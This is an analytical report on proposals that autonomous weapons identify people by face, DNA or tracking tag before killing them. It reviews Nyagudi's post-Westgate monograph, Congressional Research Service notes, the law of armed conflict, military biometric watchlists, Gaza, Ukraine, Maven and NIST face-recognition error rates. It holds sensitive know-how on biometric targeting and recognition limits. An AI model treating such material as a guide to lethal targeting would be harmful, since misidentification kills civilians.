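# Identifying people by face, DNA or tracking tag before an autonomous weapon kills them

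## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some writers have proposed that such a weapon should identify a person before using lethal force, either by recognising a face at long range or by lodging a small device in the body. One early version of the idea comes from Nyagudi Musandu Nyagudi, a security analyst in Nairobi. Nyagudi was writing a monograph about autonomous weapons when gunmen attacked the city's Westgate shopping mall in September 2013, and the attack became the monograph's main example.

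### The Westgate siege

On 21 September 2013, gunmen from al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group, entered the mall and began shooting shoppers and staff. The siege lasted four days and at least 67 people died, according to DW's *Kenya* (2020), a report on the sentencing of two men who helped the attackers.

For weeks nobody knew for certain how many attackers there had been. Nyagudi, writing that autumn, put the number at 8 to 15. A New York Police Department report later counted four, all with AK-47 rifles. CBS News' *Just 4 al-Shabab gunmen with AK-47s staged Kenya Westgate mall attack* reports that the mall's cameras had no confirmed sighting of them after 00:54 on the second day, and that the New York analysts thought all four might have escaped. In KSL's *Kenya says all terrorists died in mall attack*, a Kenyan military spokesman dismissed this and said that all four bodies had been found.

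The worst failure of identification inside the mall was between Kenyan police and soldiers. A police tactical team went in without police markings and soldiers fired on it, according to Scripps News' *Kenya Mall Was Attacked By Only 4 Men, NYPD Says*. Daily Nation's *Elite GSU member speaks out on Westgate raid* gives more detail. Neither team knew the other was there. They met at a right-angled corner and opened fire, and the soldiers realized their mistake when a policeman with a leg wound shouted "police". One officer died. Both teams then withdrew, which gave the gunmen time to regroup.

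Identifying the gunmen by name took far longer. Almost a month passed before officials confirmed the real name of even one, Hassan Abdi Dhuhulow, a Norwegian of Somali descent, CBS News reported at the time. Norway's security service conclusively identified him only in 2015, from dental records. It had watched him since his teens, and a former neighbour had already tentatively recognised him in the mall's camera footage, according to The Local's *Norwegian was terrorist in Kenya mall attack* (2015).

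This makes Westgate a slightly odd case to build the proposal on. The soldiers at the corner needed to know only whether the men in front of them were police, which a visible marking or a shared radio channel could have shown without anyone's name. A camera search for Dhuhulow could have worked only if the Kenyan forces had already had a usable photograph of him. Police also have reason enough to stop a man who is shooting at shoppers, whoever he is. Knowing a name matters more when the wanted person is doing nothing that distinguishes him from the people around him.

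### Three statements of the idea

Nyagudi (2013), in *Post-Westgate SWAT*, sets out the identification idea in two sentences, as one of eight thoughts prompted by the siege. Networked autonomous weapons could identify adversaries by long-range facial recognition, or by firing projectiles carrying small devices that "embed themselves on an attacker" and report the attacker's DNA profile. Either method would positively identify the adversary before anyone killed or captured them. In another passage, Nyagudi imagines small robots that enter a building and photograph a person or take a DNA sample, so that an aircraft outside can verify its target.

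No test supports the proposal. Nyagudi self-published the monograph in November 2013, with one named reader, an official in Kenya's police reform directorate. He assembled it from existing literature and describes the result as a "theoretical solution". The monograph contains no prototype, error rate or estimate of how long a DNA reading would take, and Nyagudi does not explain where the stored profiles for comparison would come from.

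Nyagudi is more cautious elsewhere in the same document. He lists identifying non-combatants as an unsolved difficulty, and a preparatory study in the appendix concedes that autonomous systems pick targets less discriminately than a commander might wish, so some would need a human to make the final decision. In a later text, *Lethal Autonomy of Weapons is Designed and/or Recessive*, Nyagudi holds that any weapon with lethal autonomy can fight in ways "its Human Commander does not anticipate". This is in tension with the hope that the same kind of weapon will reliably stop to check who someone is.

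*Biometric Target Recognition*, an Israel Defense magazine article written in 2016 or later, presents a similar picture from the arms industry's side. It divides an attack into recognition, incrimination and elimination, and says that weapons which recognise vehicles by their shape have already shortened the gap between recognition and incrimination. People are harder, because in a crowded city the decision depends on who the person is. For the future, the article proposes a miniature fly-shaped robot that would land on the person already marked as the target, take a sample such as a hair, and send the DNA data to the craft about to strike. This too is imagined, as the article names no such robot and no trial of one.

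Israel Defense treats a sufficiently certain identity as enough for "incrimination", yet it also lists what a commander would want to know first, including whether the person is uninvolved, a minor or an informer worth protecting, and whether relatives are nearby. A DNA match can help with some of these questions if the right facts are already on file, but it cannot show who is nearby.

The soberest statement comes from the research service that briefs the United States Congress. Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2023) observes that autonomous weapons could carry a database of the biometric identifiers of "preapproved human targets" and use it to find, select and attack those people, even where an enemy has cut or jammed communications. The April 2026 version, Congressional Research Service (2026), keeps the passage about the database. The note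 reports a disagreement without taking a side: some analysts expect more precise targeting and fewer dead civilians, while others consider such a weapon inherently unethical and possibly unlawful. It describes a possibility and no actual programme. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics in warfare surveillance raise new oversight challenges*, a summary of the 2026 version, the United States is not publicly known to possess weapons of this kind, and no public rule forbids their development. (Armed forces do already use biometrics to find people, with humans making the decision to attack.)

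Nyagudi's weapons depend on a network, whereas the congressional note's weapon is attractive because it could operate without one. A weapon with the list on board keeps working when the enemy jams the radio, but its operators can then no longer remove a name from the list or update the weapon if its target surrenders.

### What the terms mean

States have not agreed on an international definition of an autonomous weapon. A United States Defense Department directive, last revised in January 2023, defines it as any system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without "further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, March 2026). The definition depends on the operator's role, however simple or advanced the machine. A drone whose pilot picks out a man on a screen and fires is not autonomous. A loitering munition, a missile that circles while it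 searches for a target, is autonomous if its crew launches it over an area without choosing a particular target and it then finds and strikes one.

*Positive identification* is the military term for establishing what or who a target is, with the required certainty, before an attack. Often this doesn't require knowing who the target is. A patrol that establishes that a man has a rocket launcher on his shoulder, rather than a length of pipe, has made a positive identification without learning his name. Nyagudi uses the term more narrowly, to mean a match to a face or a DNA profile.

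A *biometric* is a bodily or behavioural feature used to recognise a person, such as the thumbprint that unlocks a phone. The Congressional Research Service lists DNA, fingerprints, heart signatures, voice, gait and measurements of the face or eye. A *watchlist* is a stored set of data on known people that a system compares with a new face or sample. For example, a railway station might compare faces on its camera with photographs of three hundred wanted men. The database of preapproved targets would also be a watchlist, but a match would lead to a missile strike instead of an arrest.

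Face recognition runs in three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The software detects a face in an image, converts its features into a mathematical representation called a template, and compares the template with one or more stored faces. The comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces are. A score of 0.95 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

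The comparison can take two forms. A *one-to-one comparison* tests whether a person is one particular named person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. A *one-to-many search* tests whether a person is anyone on a watchlist, as when an American airport system compares a traveller's live photograph with stored passport pictures. The fly-shaped robot would perform a one-to-one comparison, since somebody has already named its target. Identifying unknown gunmen who burst into a mall takes a one-to-many search. Other things being equal, the search is more prone to error, because each extra name on the list increases the chance that an innocent person will resemble somebody on it.

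A person is a *lawful target* while the law of armed conflict allows them to be attacked. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks is normally a lawful target, but the same soldier unconscious from wounds is not. His face and DNA are the same in both cases, so a biometric system would return the same result.

### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and customary rules on how the parties to a war may fight, regardless of which of them was right to go to war. Its best-known treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. The law requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions beforehand, including checking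 the target. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Nyagudi gives a compatible summary, which includes the ability to call off an attack when the target's status changes, and adds that a weapon must go beyond physical identity and determine whether a person is friend, foe or neutral. Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross insists the law addresses the humans who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not machines.

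These rules apply only in armed conflict. Outside it, human rights law governs the police and permits them to kill in much narrower circumstances, broadly only when nothing less will protect life. It can be hard to tell which rules apply, as in the Westgate attack, which Nyagudi calls a "hybrid combat scenario" that needed both a military response and a police investigation. A weapon built for one set of rules might well not be acceptable under the other.

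### The argument in six premises

None of these texts lays the proposal out as an argument, so it helps to do that for them. The conclusion would be that an autonomous weapon may kill a person whom it has identified by biometric means. To get there, a defender needs something like the following:

1. A machine can recognise a listed face at working distance.
2. A match makes it likely enough that this is the listed person.
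3. An embedded device can confirm or preserve the identification.
4. The identification survives the passage from one machine to another.
5. The law allows the attacker to kill the identified person.
6. A check of identity by these means is sufficient verification for an attack.

"Working distance" in the first premise means the range at which the weapon's sensors would view the person, including the light, angle and movement at that range. At Westgate, they would have had to view people through smoke inside a burning building. Error rates from tests on good photographs are a poor guide to accuracy in such conditions.

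The second premise is separate from the first, though the two sound alike. A system that rarely mistakes one face for another can still raise mostly false alarms if it scans thousands of people and the wanted man is hardly ever among them. Nyagudi gives no figure for what counts as "likely enough" when identifying a person. He does say, about a weapon's confidence in its own data, that 50% may be acceptable in some operations while 95% may be insufficient in others.

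The third premise combines confirming an identification with preserving one, which are different tasks. A DNA reading might confirm that the man with the matching face is the man on the list, if the list includes his DNA as well as his photograph. A tag, meaning a device or mark that lets a system follow a person or recognise him again, might preserve an earlier identification as he walks through a crowd. It cannot make that identification more accurate, so if the face match was wrong, the weapon will follow the wrong man. Firing a device into somebody's body is also itself a use of force, and it happens before the confirmation.

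The fourth premise follows from the word "networked". If one machine identifies a person by face and another fires, the second must aim at that same person, not someone nearby, after whatever delay the network adds.

The fifth premise concerns the judgement that put a person on the list, not engineering. Somebody listed him because of what he had done or what role he held, and even a perfect match confirms only that he is the person listed. The judgement may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been right then and wrong by the time of the attack. The sixth premise treats confirming identity as the whole check, but the duty of *target verification* is to do everything feasible to check that the target may be attacked. Even if the weapon finds the right man at a time when he is a lawful target, the match gives no information about other people nearby, such as a family in the next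 room.

A defender can drop the premise about embedded devices if the weapon relies on faces alone, and can avoid most of the problems with handovers if the weapon carries its own watchlist and does its own firing. Every version of the proposal needs the other four premises. The factual premises can also support one another, since a DNA reading could expose a false face match before the weapon fires. The premise about lawful killing has no similar check. If the people who drew up the list were wrong about a man, better recognition makes the weapon more likely to kill him.

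## What armed forces have built and used

There is no publicly documented case of a weapon recognizing a person's face and then firing on them without a human decision in between. Armed forces have used biometrics for two decades to find people whom soldiers then captured or killed, and the United States Air Force has paid for face recognition on a small drone. Neither of the two 2020 events that people often cite as counterexamples, the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist and a drone attack in Libya, has been shown to be one.

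Secrecy limits what the lack of public evidence can prove. The available evidence also varies in quality. An auditor's count of people captured or killed deserves more weight than a contract, which shows only what a government paid for, and a contract deserves more weight than a product page.

### Watchlists in Iraq and Afghanistan

The American military's biometric programme is the best-documented case. In 2004 the Defense Department hired Lockheed Martin to start building a biometric database, mainly of fingerprints. The head of its biometrics office argued that in a war without uniforms or front lines, "knowing who is an enemy is essential", according to *How the U.S. Military’s Facial Recognition System Works* (2019), an article that draws on slides by the director of the military's biometrics agency. The start was poor. In 2009 the department's inspector general found the system still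 deeply flawed, and the department could point to only five positive matches from 150 searches. (It's hard to know how bad that is without knowing how many of the people searched for were in the database.)

By 2019 the agency claimed to hold data on 7.4 million people, most of it from operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Some were detainees, but the military could also take data from voter registration, job vetting and the recruits of allied armies, so having a record in the database did not imply guilt. The watchlist covered far fewer people. The military added more than 213,000 people to it between 2008 and 2017. Troops could load mission-specific lists onto handheld devices that compared fingerprints, irises and faces.

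The only official figures on the results of the US military's use of biometrics come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *DOD Biometrics and Forensics* (2017) reports that since 2008 the Department of Defense had used biometric and forensic capabilities to capture or kill 1,700 people and to deny 92,000 people access to military bases.

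The figure of 1,700 combines captures with killings, and biometrics with forensic work such as recovering a fingerprint from an object. GAO does not divide it into faces, fingerprints and DNA, but faces probably account for a small share, since Biometric Update reports that fingerprints remained the military's most widely used biometric. A drone cannot read a fingerprint from the air. The figure is therefore evidence that armed forces kill people partly because of biometric matches, but almost no evidence that a camera on a weapon could do the matching.

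The military lost control of some of what it collected. The Taliban seized some of the handheld devices when they took Afghanistan in August 2021, The Intercept reported that month, though it was unclear how much of the data they could read. A year later, researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American devices on eBay. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that one held the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq. A weapon that carried its own watchlist, as in the Congressional Research Service's version of the proposal, could leak data in the same way if it crashed without exploding.

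### Face recognition on a small drone

RealNetworks, a Seattle company, makes a face recognition platform called SAFR, and the Air Force funded several projects to adapt it. An award of about $946,000 in 2020 paid for combining face recognition from drones, body-worn cameras and fixed cameras to protect troops, according to Inknowvation's *Consolidating Face Recognition Intelligence across UAS, Body-Worn, and Fixed Video Cameras*. Another project, announced in April 2021, put the software on a ground robot for perimeter protection and rescue work (SAFR, 2021).

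In October 2021, RealNetworks began a $729,056 contract to adapt SAFR, its face recognition software, to an autonomous small drone for special operations, surveillance and reconnaissance. HigherGov's *Implement Face Recognition on Autonomous sUAS for Identification and Intelligence-Gathering* ("sUAS" means small unmanned aircraft system) reproduces the contract's abstract. The software had to work over poor or broken communications and give useful information to remote human operators. It was also meant to "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot".

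That last phrase is the alarming part of the contract, but the abstract doesn't define "response". It could mean that the drone follows the person, flies closer for a better picture or sends an alert. The abstract mentions no weapon. The research project was small, with an estimated three full-time staff, and closed in December 2022. The Air Force clearly wanted face recognition to work aboard an autonomous aircraft, but the record doesn't show that anyone flew such an aircraft on a mission.

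Some press coverage went further than the contract. Gizmodo's headline, *Yikes, the U.S. Is Now Using Facial Recognition Rigged Drones*, describes the military as already using the system, though the article notes that such small drones are not typically armed. Vice's *US Military Signs Contract to Put Facial Recognition on Drones* expands the contract's abbreviation "ISR" to include "target acquisition", although the R ordinarily stands for reconnaissance. Vice does note that the contract doesn't mention the large armed Predator and Reaper drones. It also sensibly points out that the technology could still contribute to a killing if the small drone identified someone and a different human or machine fired the weapon. That would depend on the argument's fourth premise, that an identification still holds after it passes from one machine to another.

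SAFR describes peaceful uses to the press and military ones to customers. TechSpot's *USAF begins implementing facial recognition on some of its drone fleet* repeats the company's examples of rescue missions, perimeter protection and domestic searches, and its accuracy figure of 98.85%. On an undated product page for "tactical drones and ground robots", SAFR offers "positive ID" of known persons of interest and gives the accuracy as 99.87%. It also claims to recognise faces from a kilometre away and from as few as 50 pixels per face. The range depends heavily on the camera, since a long enough lens can put 50 pixels on a distant face. Neither source gives the watchlist size or separates false matches from missed matches, so both percentages are nearly useless for judging a weapon.

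The Israeli arms company Rafael owns half of SightX, a joint venture with the face recognition company AnyVision. SightX demonstrated small drones and a dog-like robot to security clients. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics planned for AnyVision JV’s first drones for military use*, the companies said that the machines would map a building and detect whether the people inside were armed, and that the drones would identify those people by face "in the future". The machines were meant to scout ahead of infantry, but the drones were apparently noisy enough that a defender could have shot one down within a few attempts.

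### Checkpoints in Gaza and the dead in Ukraine

Two recent wars have brought face recognition close to the fighting, in both cases with people acting on the results.

The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the Israeli military had used facial recognition in Gaza, first to look for hostages taken in the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and then to pick suspected militants out of crowds of displaced Palestinians. Israeli intelligence officers, officials and soldiers, speaking anonymously, told the newspaper that the system combined software from the Israeli company Corsight with Google Photos. One officer said it had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

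The best-known person it flagged is the poet Mosab Abu Toha. He was walking south with his family in November 2023 when soldiers at a checkpoint called him out of the crowd. According to the intelligence officers, cameras had matched his face to someone on a list of wanted people. Soldiers blindfolded, beat and interrogated him, he said, and released him two days later, telling him it had been a mistake. Nobody has published an error rate for the system, so his case proves that such mistakes happen without showing how often. He survived because a match at that checkpoint led to detention, which gave somebody time to find out that it was wrong. (Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated Gazans as suspected militants, is a separate matter.)

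Ukraine's defence ministry began using face recognition from the American company Clearview AI in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Clearview searches billions of photographs copied from the internet, including the Russian social network VKontakte. In April 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers in the first 50 days of the invasion, and that volunteers had used the results to contact hundreds of families. Time reported that by November 2023 more than 1,500 Ukrainian officials were using the service and had identified over 230,000 Russians who took part in the invasion. No independent body has checked how many of those identifications were right.

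The Ukrainian numbers show that an army can match large numbers of enemy soldiers to names. They are poor evidence about recognising a man who is running and wearing a helmet, because a dead body lies still and can be photographed from close by. The person photographed is also already dead, so a false match can't kill them, although a family may be told that a living son is dead.

### Fakhrizadeh and the Kargu-2

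Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear programme, died on 27 November 2020 when a machine gun mounted in a pickup truck fired on his car east of Tehran. Early Iranian reports described a gun battle between attackers and bodyguards. But on 6 December Ali Fadavi, deputy commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said no attackers had been at the scene. He said a satellite-controlled gun using artificial intelligence had zoomed in on Fakhrizadeh's face and fired so precisely that it missed his wife, 25 centimetres away.

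Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi published a much more detailed account in the New York Times in September 2021, based on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials, among others. They reported that Israel carried out the killing, and that a sniper more than a thousand miles away aimed and fired the gun by satellite link. The team had used a camera in a second parked car to confirm that Fakhrizadeh was driving. The software only corrected the aim for the 1.6-second delay in the link, the shaking of the gun as it fired and the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car.

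Both accounts describe a remote-controlled gun that used computers to help it hit a small target. They differ over whether the gun used the target's face, but even Fadavi described a gun that aimed at a face, not one that identified whose face it was. Both accounts come from interested parties. Iran's security services had failed to protect a man they knew to be at risk, and crediting an extraordinary weapon made that failure less embarrassing. The officials who spoke to the newspaper also had their own motives. But the press account explains what each part of the system did, and if it is right, the weapon was not autonomous under the American definition, because a human chose the target and fired.

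In a few sentences of a March 2021 report, a United Nations panel of experts said that forces allied to Libya's government had used drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" against convoys and retreating fighters in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge into its target. The panel said the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. It did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating this way, and it published no evidence of which mode the drones had been in. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

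Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones* recalls the panel's report and adds that the drones "allegedly also had facial recognition software". Even if they did, the software would have been of little use in the attacks the panel described, which were on vehicles and on retreating fighters whom an attacker would want to hit regardless of who they were. The Kargu-2 might be an early case of a weapon choosing its own target in combat, though the evidence for that is thin, and there is no good evidence that it picked out an individual.

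### Finding a vehicle or a human shape

Much of what people call AI targeting does not identify individuals. A program that labels part of a video as "truck" or "person" compares it with what it has learned about trucks and people in general. It needs no watchlist and would label a soldier and a farmer the same way. Some Ukrainian drones also track a target that the pilot has selected, so that they can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. The tracking software follows a patch of the picture and has no information about who is in it. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

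The wars of 2026 have so far added more evidence of this kind, but no well-documented case has emerged from Iran, Ukraine or Sudan of a weapon selecting its victim by face. The largest claim concerns Maven, an American programme that began by using AI to find objects in drone video and now combines data from satellites, radar, drones and intelligence reports. Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

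Maven's history shows how detection without identification can go wrong. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost an arm and both friends died. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. Maven had apparently detected a real vehicle, but the attack depended on a human's judgement about who the men were and what they were doing.

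In February 2024 a strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, an American official said that month that computer vision had helped find the targets in that series of strikes. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that when Airwars and a newspaper later asked US Central Command about the use of AI, it replied that it "did not know".

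### Airwars' study of Somalia

The only attempt to measure whether early AI targeting changed the number of civilian deaths is *Maven's dawn*, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. It, too, concerns the analysis of imagery. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, with models first trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a news summary, gives the results:

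| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two thirds of the increase corresponds to the greater number of strikes. The rest reflects a rise in the average number of deaths per strike. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine incidents, so a single bad attack could shift the rate noticeably.

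Besides Maven, the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *THE HIDDEN US WAR IN SOMALIA* (2019) found that reported air strikes then increased dramatically, and that the directive reportedly weakened protections for civilians. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve attacks. These changes could explain the whole pattern without Maven, or Maven could have made the looser rules deadlier by finding targets faster. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

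The count is uncertain. Several forces fight in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria risk blaming the United States for attacks by others, while covert American strikes may be missed if the criteria are narrow. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an earlier tally for the whole campaign since 2007, put the deaths with fair or confirmed reporting at 91 to 167, while the American military had confirmed five. The study's two minimums add up to 104 in four years alone, which suggests it also includes deaths with weaker reporting.

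Shabibi claims only that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the data support that. The data can't show that Maven caused the rise, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If an armed force began selecting people by face without disclosing it, outside monitors counting the dead would have the same difficulty detecting it.

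## Recognising a face from a distance

The argument's first premise is that a machine can recognise a listed face at working distance. With posed photographs, the best software searches 12 million people for the right one and fails about once in a thousand searches. Recognition also works fairly well at 300 metres if the camera has a long lens and the person cooperates. It works much less well on people filmed from farther away or from a drone. In the main published tests under those conditions, the best system missed between a third and a little over half of the listed people, even with a match threshold loose enough to raise a false alarm for one unlisted person in a hundred. Nobody has published a test under combat conditions.

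### From a picture to a score

Once a detector has marked a face, the software rotates and resizes it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. Accuracy figures leave out undetected faces if the tester counts only the faces the software found. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested a commercial system already in forensic use. At its default setting, the system failed on 22% of the images, mostly small faces in security-camera stills and video. Lowering the minimum distance it required between the eyes cut the failures to 3.3%.

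A neural network then produces the template, which is a list of numbers. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-range system called FarSight, whose face templates hold 512 numbers plus one for picture quality. Developers train such networks on millions of labelled photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the width of the nose.

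Many systems compare templates by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

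Suppose a template had only two numbers. The watchlist holds (3, 4) for a wanted man, and a camera produces (4, 3) for a passer-by. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each template, drawn as an arrow, has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A second passer-by, with the template (5, 0), scores 15/25, or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, the system declares a match for the first passer-by but not the second.

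Scores from different face recognition systems are not comparable. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in *Face Recognition* (2026) using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored the pair 0.41, and one from 2014 scored it 0.56. The 0.41 was the strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high with the 2025 algorithm. About one in 500 such pairs would reach 0.56 with the 2014 algorithm, and Grother counts that result as a failure.

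### Two errors and one threshold

A false match occurs when the system declares a match between two different people. A missed match occurs when it fails to recognise somebody on the watchlist. In the two-number example, lowering the threshold to 0.50 would match the passer-by who scored 0.60. Raising it to 0.97 would rule out the one who scored 0.96, which would be a missed match if he is the wanted man. A threshold of 0.80 avoids both errors in that example, but among thousands of real faces, some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of photographs of the same person, so no threshold removes every error.

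In a one-to-one comparison, the *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The *miss rate* is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall below it. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives a middling example. One company's software came 112th on border photographs in a test with more than 350 entries, missing 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million.

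A one-to-many search needs different definitions, because each person is compared with everyone on the list. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of unlisted people for whom the search returns at least one match. Its miss rate is the share of listed people for whom the search does not return their own entry above the threshold. If each comparison had the same independent chance p of a false match, a list of N people would give a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, a list of 10,000 people would give a rate of about 1%. The formula is only a rough guide, because relatives resemble each other and some developers adjust scores for the length of the list.

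In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about one in 19. The ACLU had left the software's confidence threshold at its default of 80%. Amazon replied that police should use at least 95%, and soon afterwards raised its recommendation to 99%. It then ran its own test with more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches at 99%.

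Amazon was right that the threshold mattered, but the ACLU's result also shows how searching a long list multiplies small errors. Comparing 535 politicians with 25,000 photographs takes about 13 million comparisons, so even an error rate of roughly one in 480,000 produced 28 false matches. The test could not measure how many true matches a stricter threshold would miss, because the politicians were not supposed to be among the arrest photographs.

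A single accuracy percentage doesn't show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) describes software from the Japanese company NEC as correctly identifying people 99.85% of the time. That figure is 100% minus the software's miss rate of 0.15% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and it would change if the threshold were different.

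Grother distinguishes two ways of running a search. In an investigation, the software returns a list of candidates for a person to review. In what Grother calls "lights out" identification, the system accepts any result above the threshold without human review. An autonomous weapon would use lights-out identification, so the software's success at producing leads for detectives is weaker evidence than it seems that the weapon would identify people correctly.

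### NIST's results on posed and poor photographs

NIST runs the main independent test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, a company that enters the test, gives detailed results from March 2023. For each result below, the software searched 1.6 million photographs at a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

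| Photograph used for the search | Conditions | Best miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | Posed, facing the camera, controlled setting | 0.10% |
| Border crossing | Inexpensive camera, uneven light | 0.16% |
| Webcam | Inexpensive camera, head sometimes turned | 0.65% |
| Immigration kiosk | Fixed camera above a screen, face usually tilted down | 4.77% |
| Profile mugshot | Posed, seen from the side | 5.89% |

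The kiosk result is the most relevant to a drone because the camera photographs people partly from above. They look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees. Although they are standing still and close to the camera, the best software missed almost fifty times as many of them as it did people in mugshots.

Poor photographs cause more misses when the software must work "lights-out", with no human checking its matches. Neurotechnology's software missed 24.12% of people photographed at the kiosk when a match had to score above a threshold. It missed 5.10% when NIST dropped the threshold and checked only whether the right person ranked first. In about a fifth of searches, then, the software ranked the right person first but with a score too low to act on. NIST (2019) had already described this problem, reporting that for at least 5% of images, true and false matches could not be told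 apart by score and a human had to decide.

The leading software has improved since 2023. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, reports that it came first in NIST's search for mugshots among 12 million people and that its errors on border photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. In an informal test, Grother placed his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched with ten algorithms. They found him, with high scores, from a picture in full profile and from another with his head pitched by 55 degrees. The test covered only one man's face, but such results would have been hard to get a few years ago.

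Grother says a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, and the photograph is unmanipulated, not too old and of reasonable quality. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the acceptable range of pose, light, sharpness and similar factors. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) similarly warns that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

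Face recognition software used to be unreliable on video of people who are not posing, but it now works well on much of it. In *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compare the best software NIST tested on such video in 2015 with the best it tested in 2024. In an airport concourse, with 48,000 people on the list, the miss rate fell from 35% to 5%, at a setting that allowed ten false alarms in 48 hours of footage. In a public space it fell from 26% to 1%. Television news footage remained difficult, because people in it often turn away from the camera and the reference photographs are also unposed. The miss rate there fell from 62% to 20%, even though the list had only 935 people and the setting allowed 100 false alarms in less than 12 hours.

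These are the best results from 31 algorithms by 11 developers, and Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm matters. An army that bought an average product, or failed to update a good one, would get worse results.

### Faces at hundreds of metres and from drones

The largest public body of evidence on long-range recognition comes from BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, runs the programme. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, BRIAR aims to recognise people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from towers and drones looking down at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Research teams for BRIAR have filmed thousands of volunteers at distances of up to 1,000 metres, at downward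 angles of up to 50 degrees, and from drones as high as 400 metres.

Hom and colleagues report NIST's test of face recognition on long-range video, with 48,000 people on the list and a false alarm rate of 1%. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even through strongly disturbed air, but accuracy dropped significantly at 650 metres and beyond. The conditions were favourable because the cameras had long lenses and the people cooperated.

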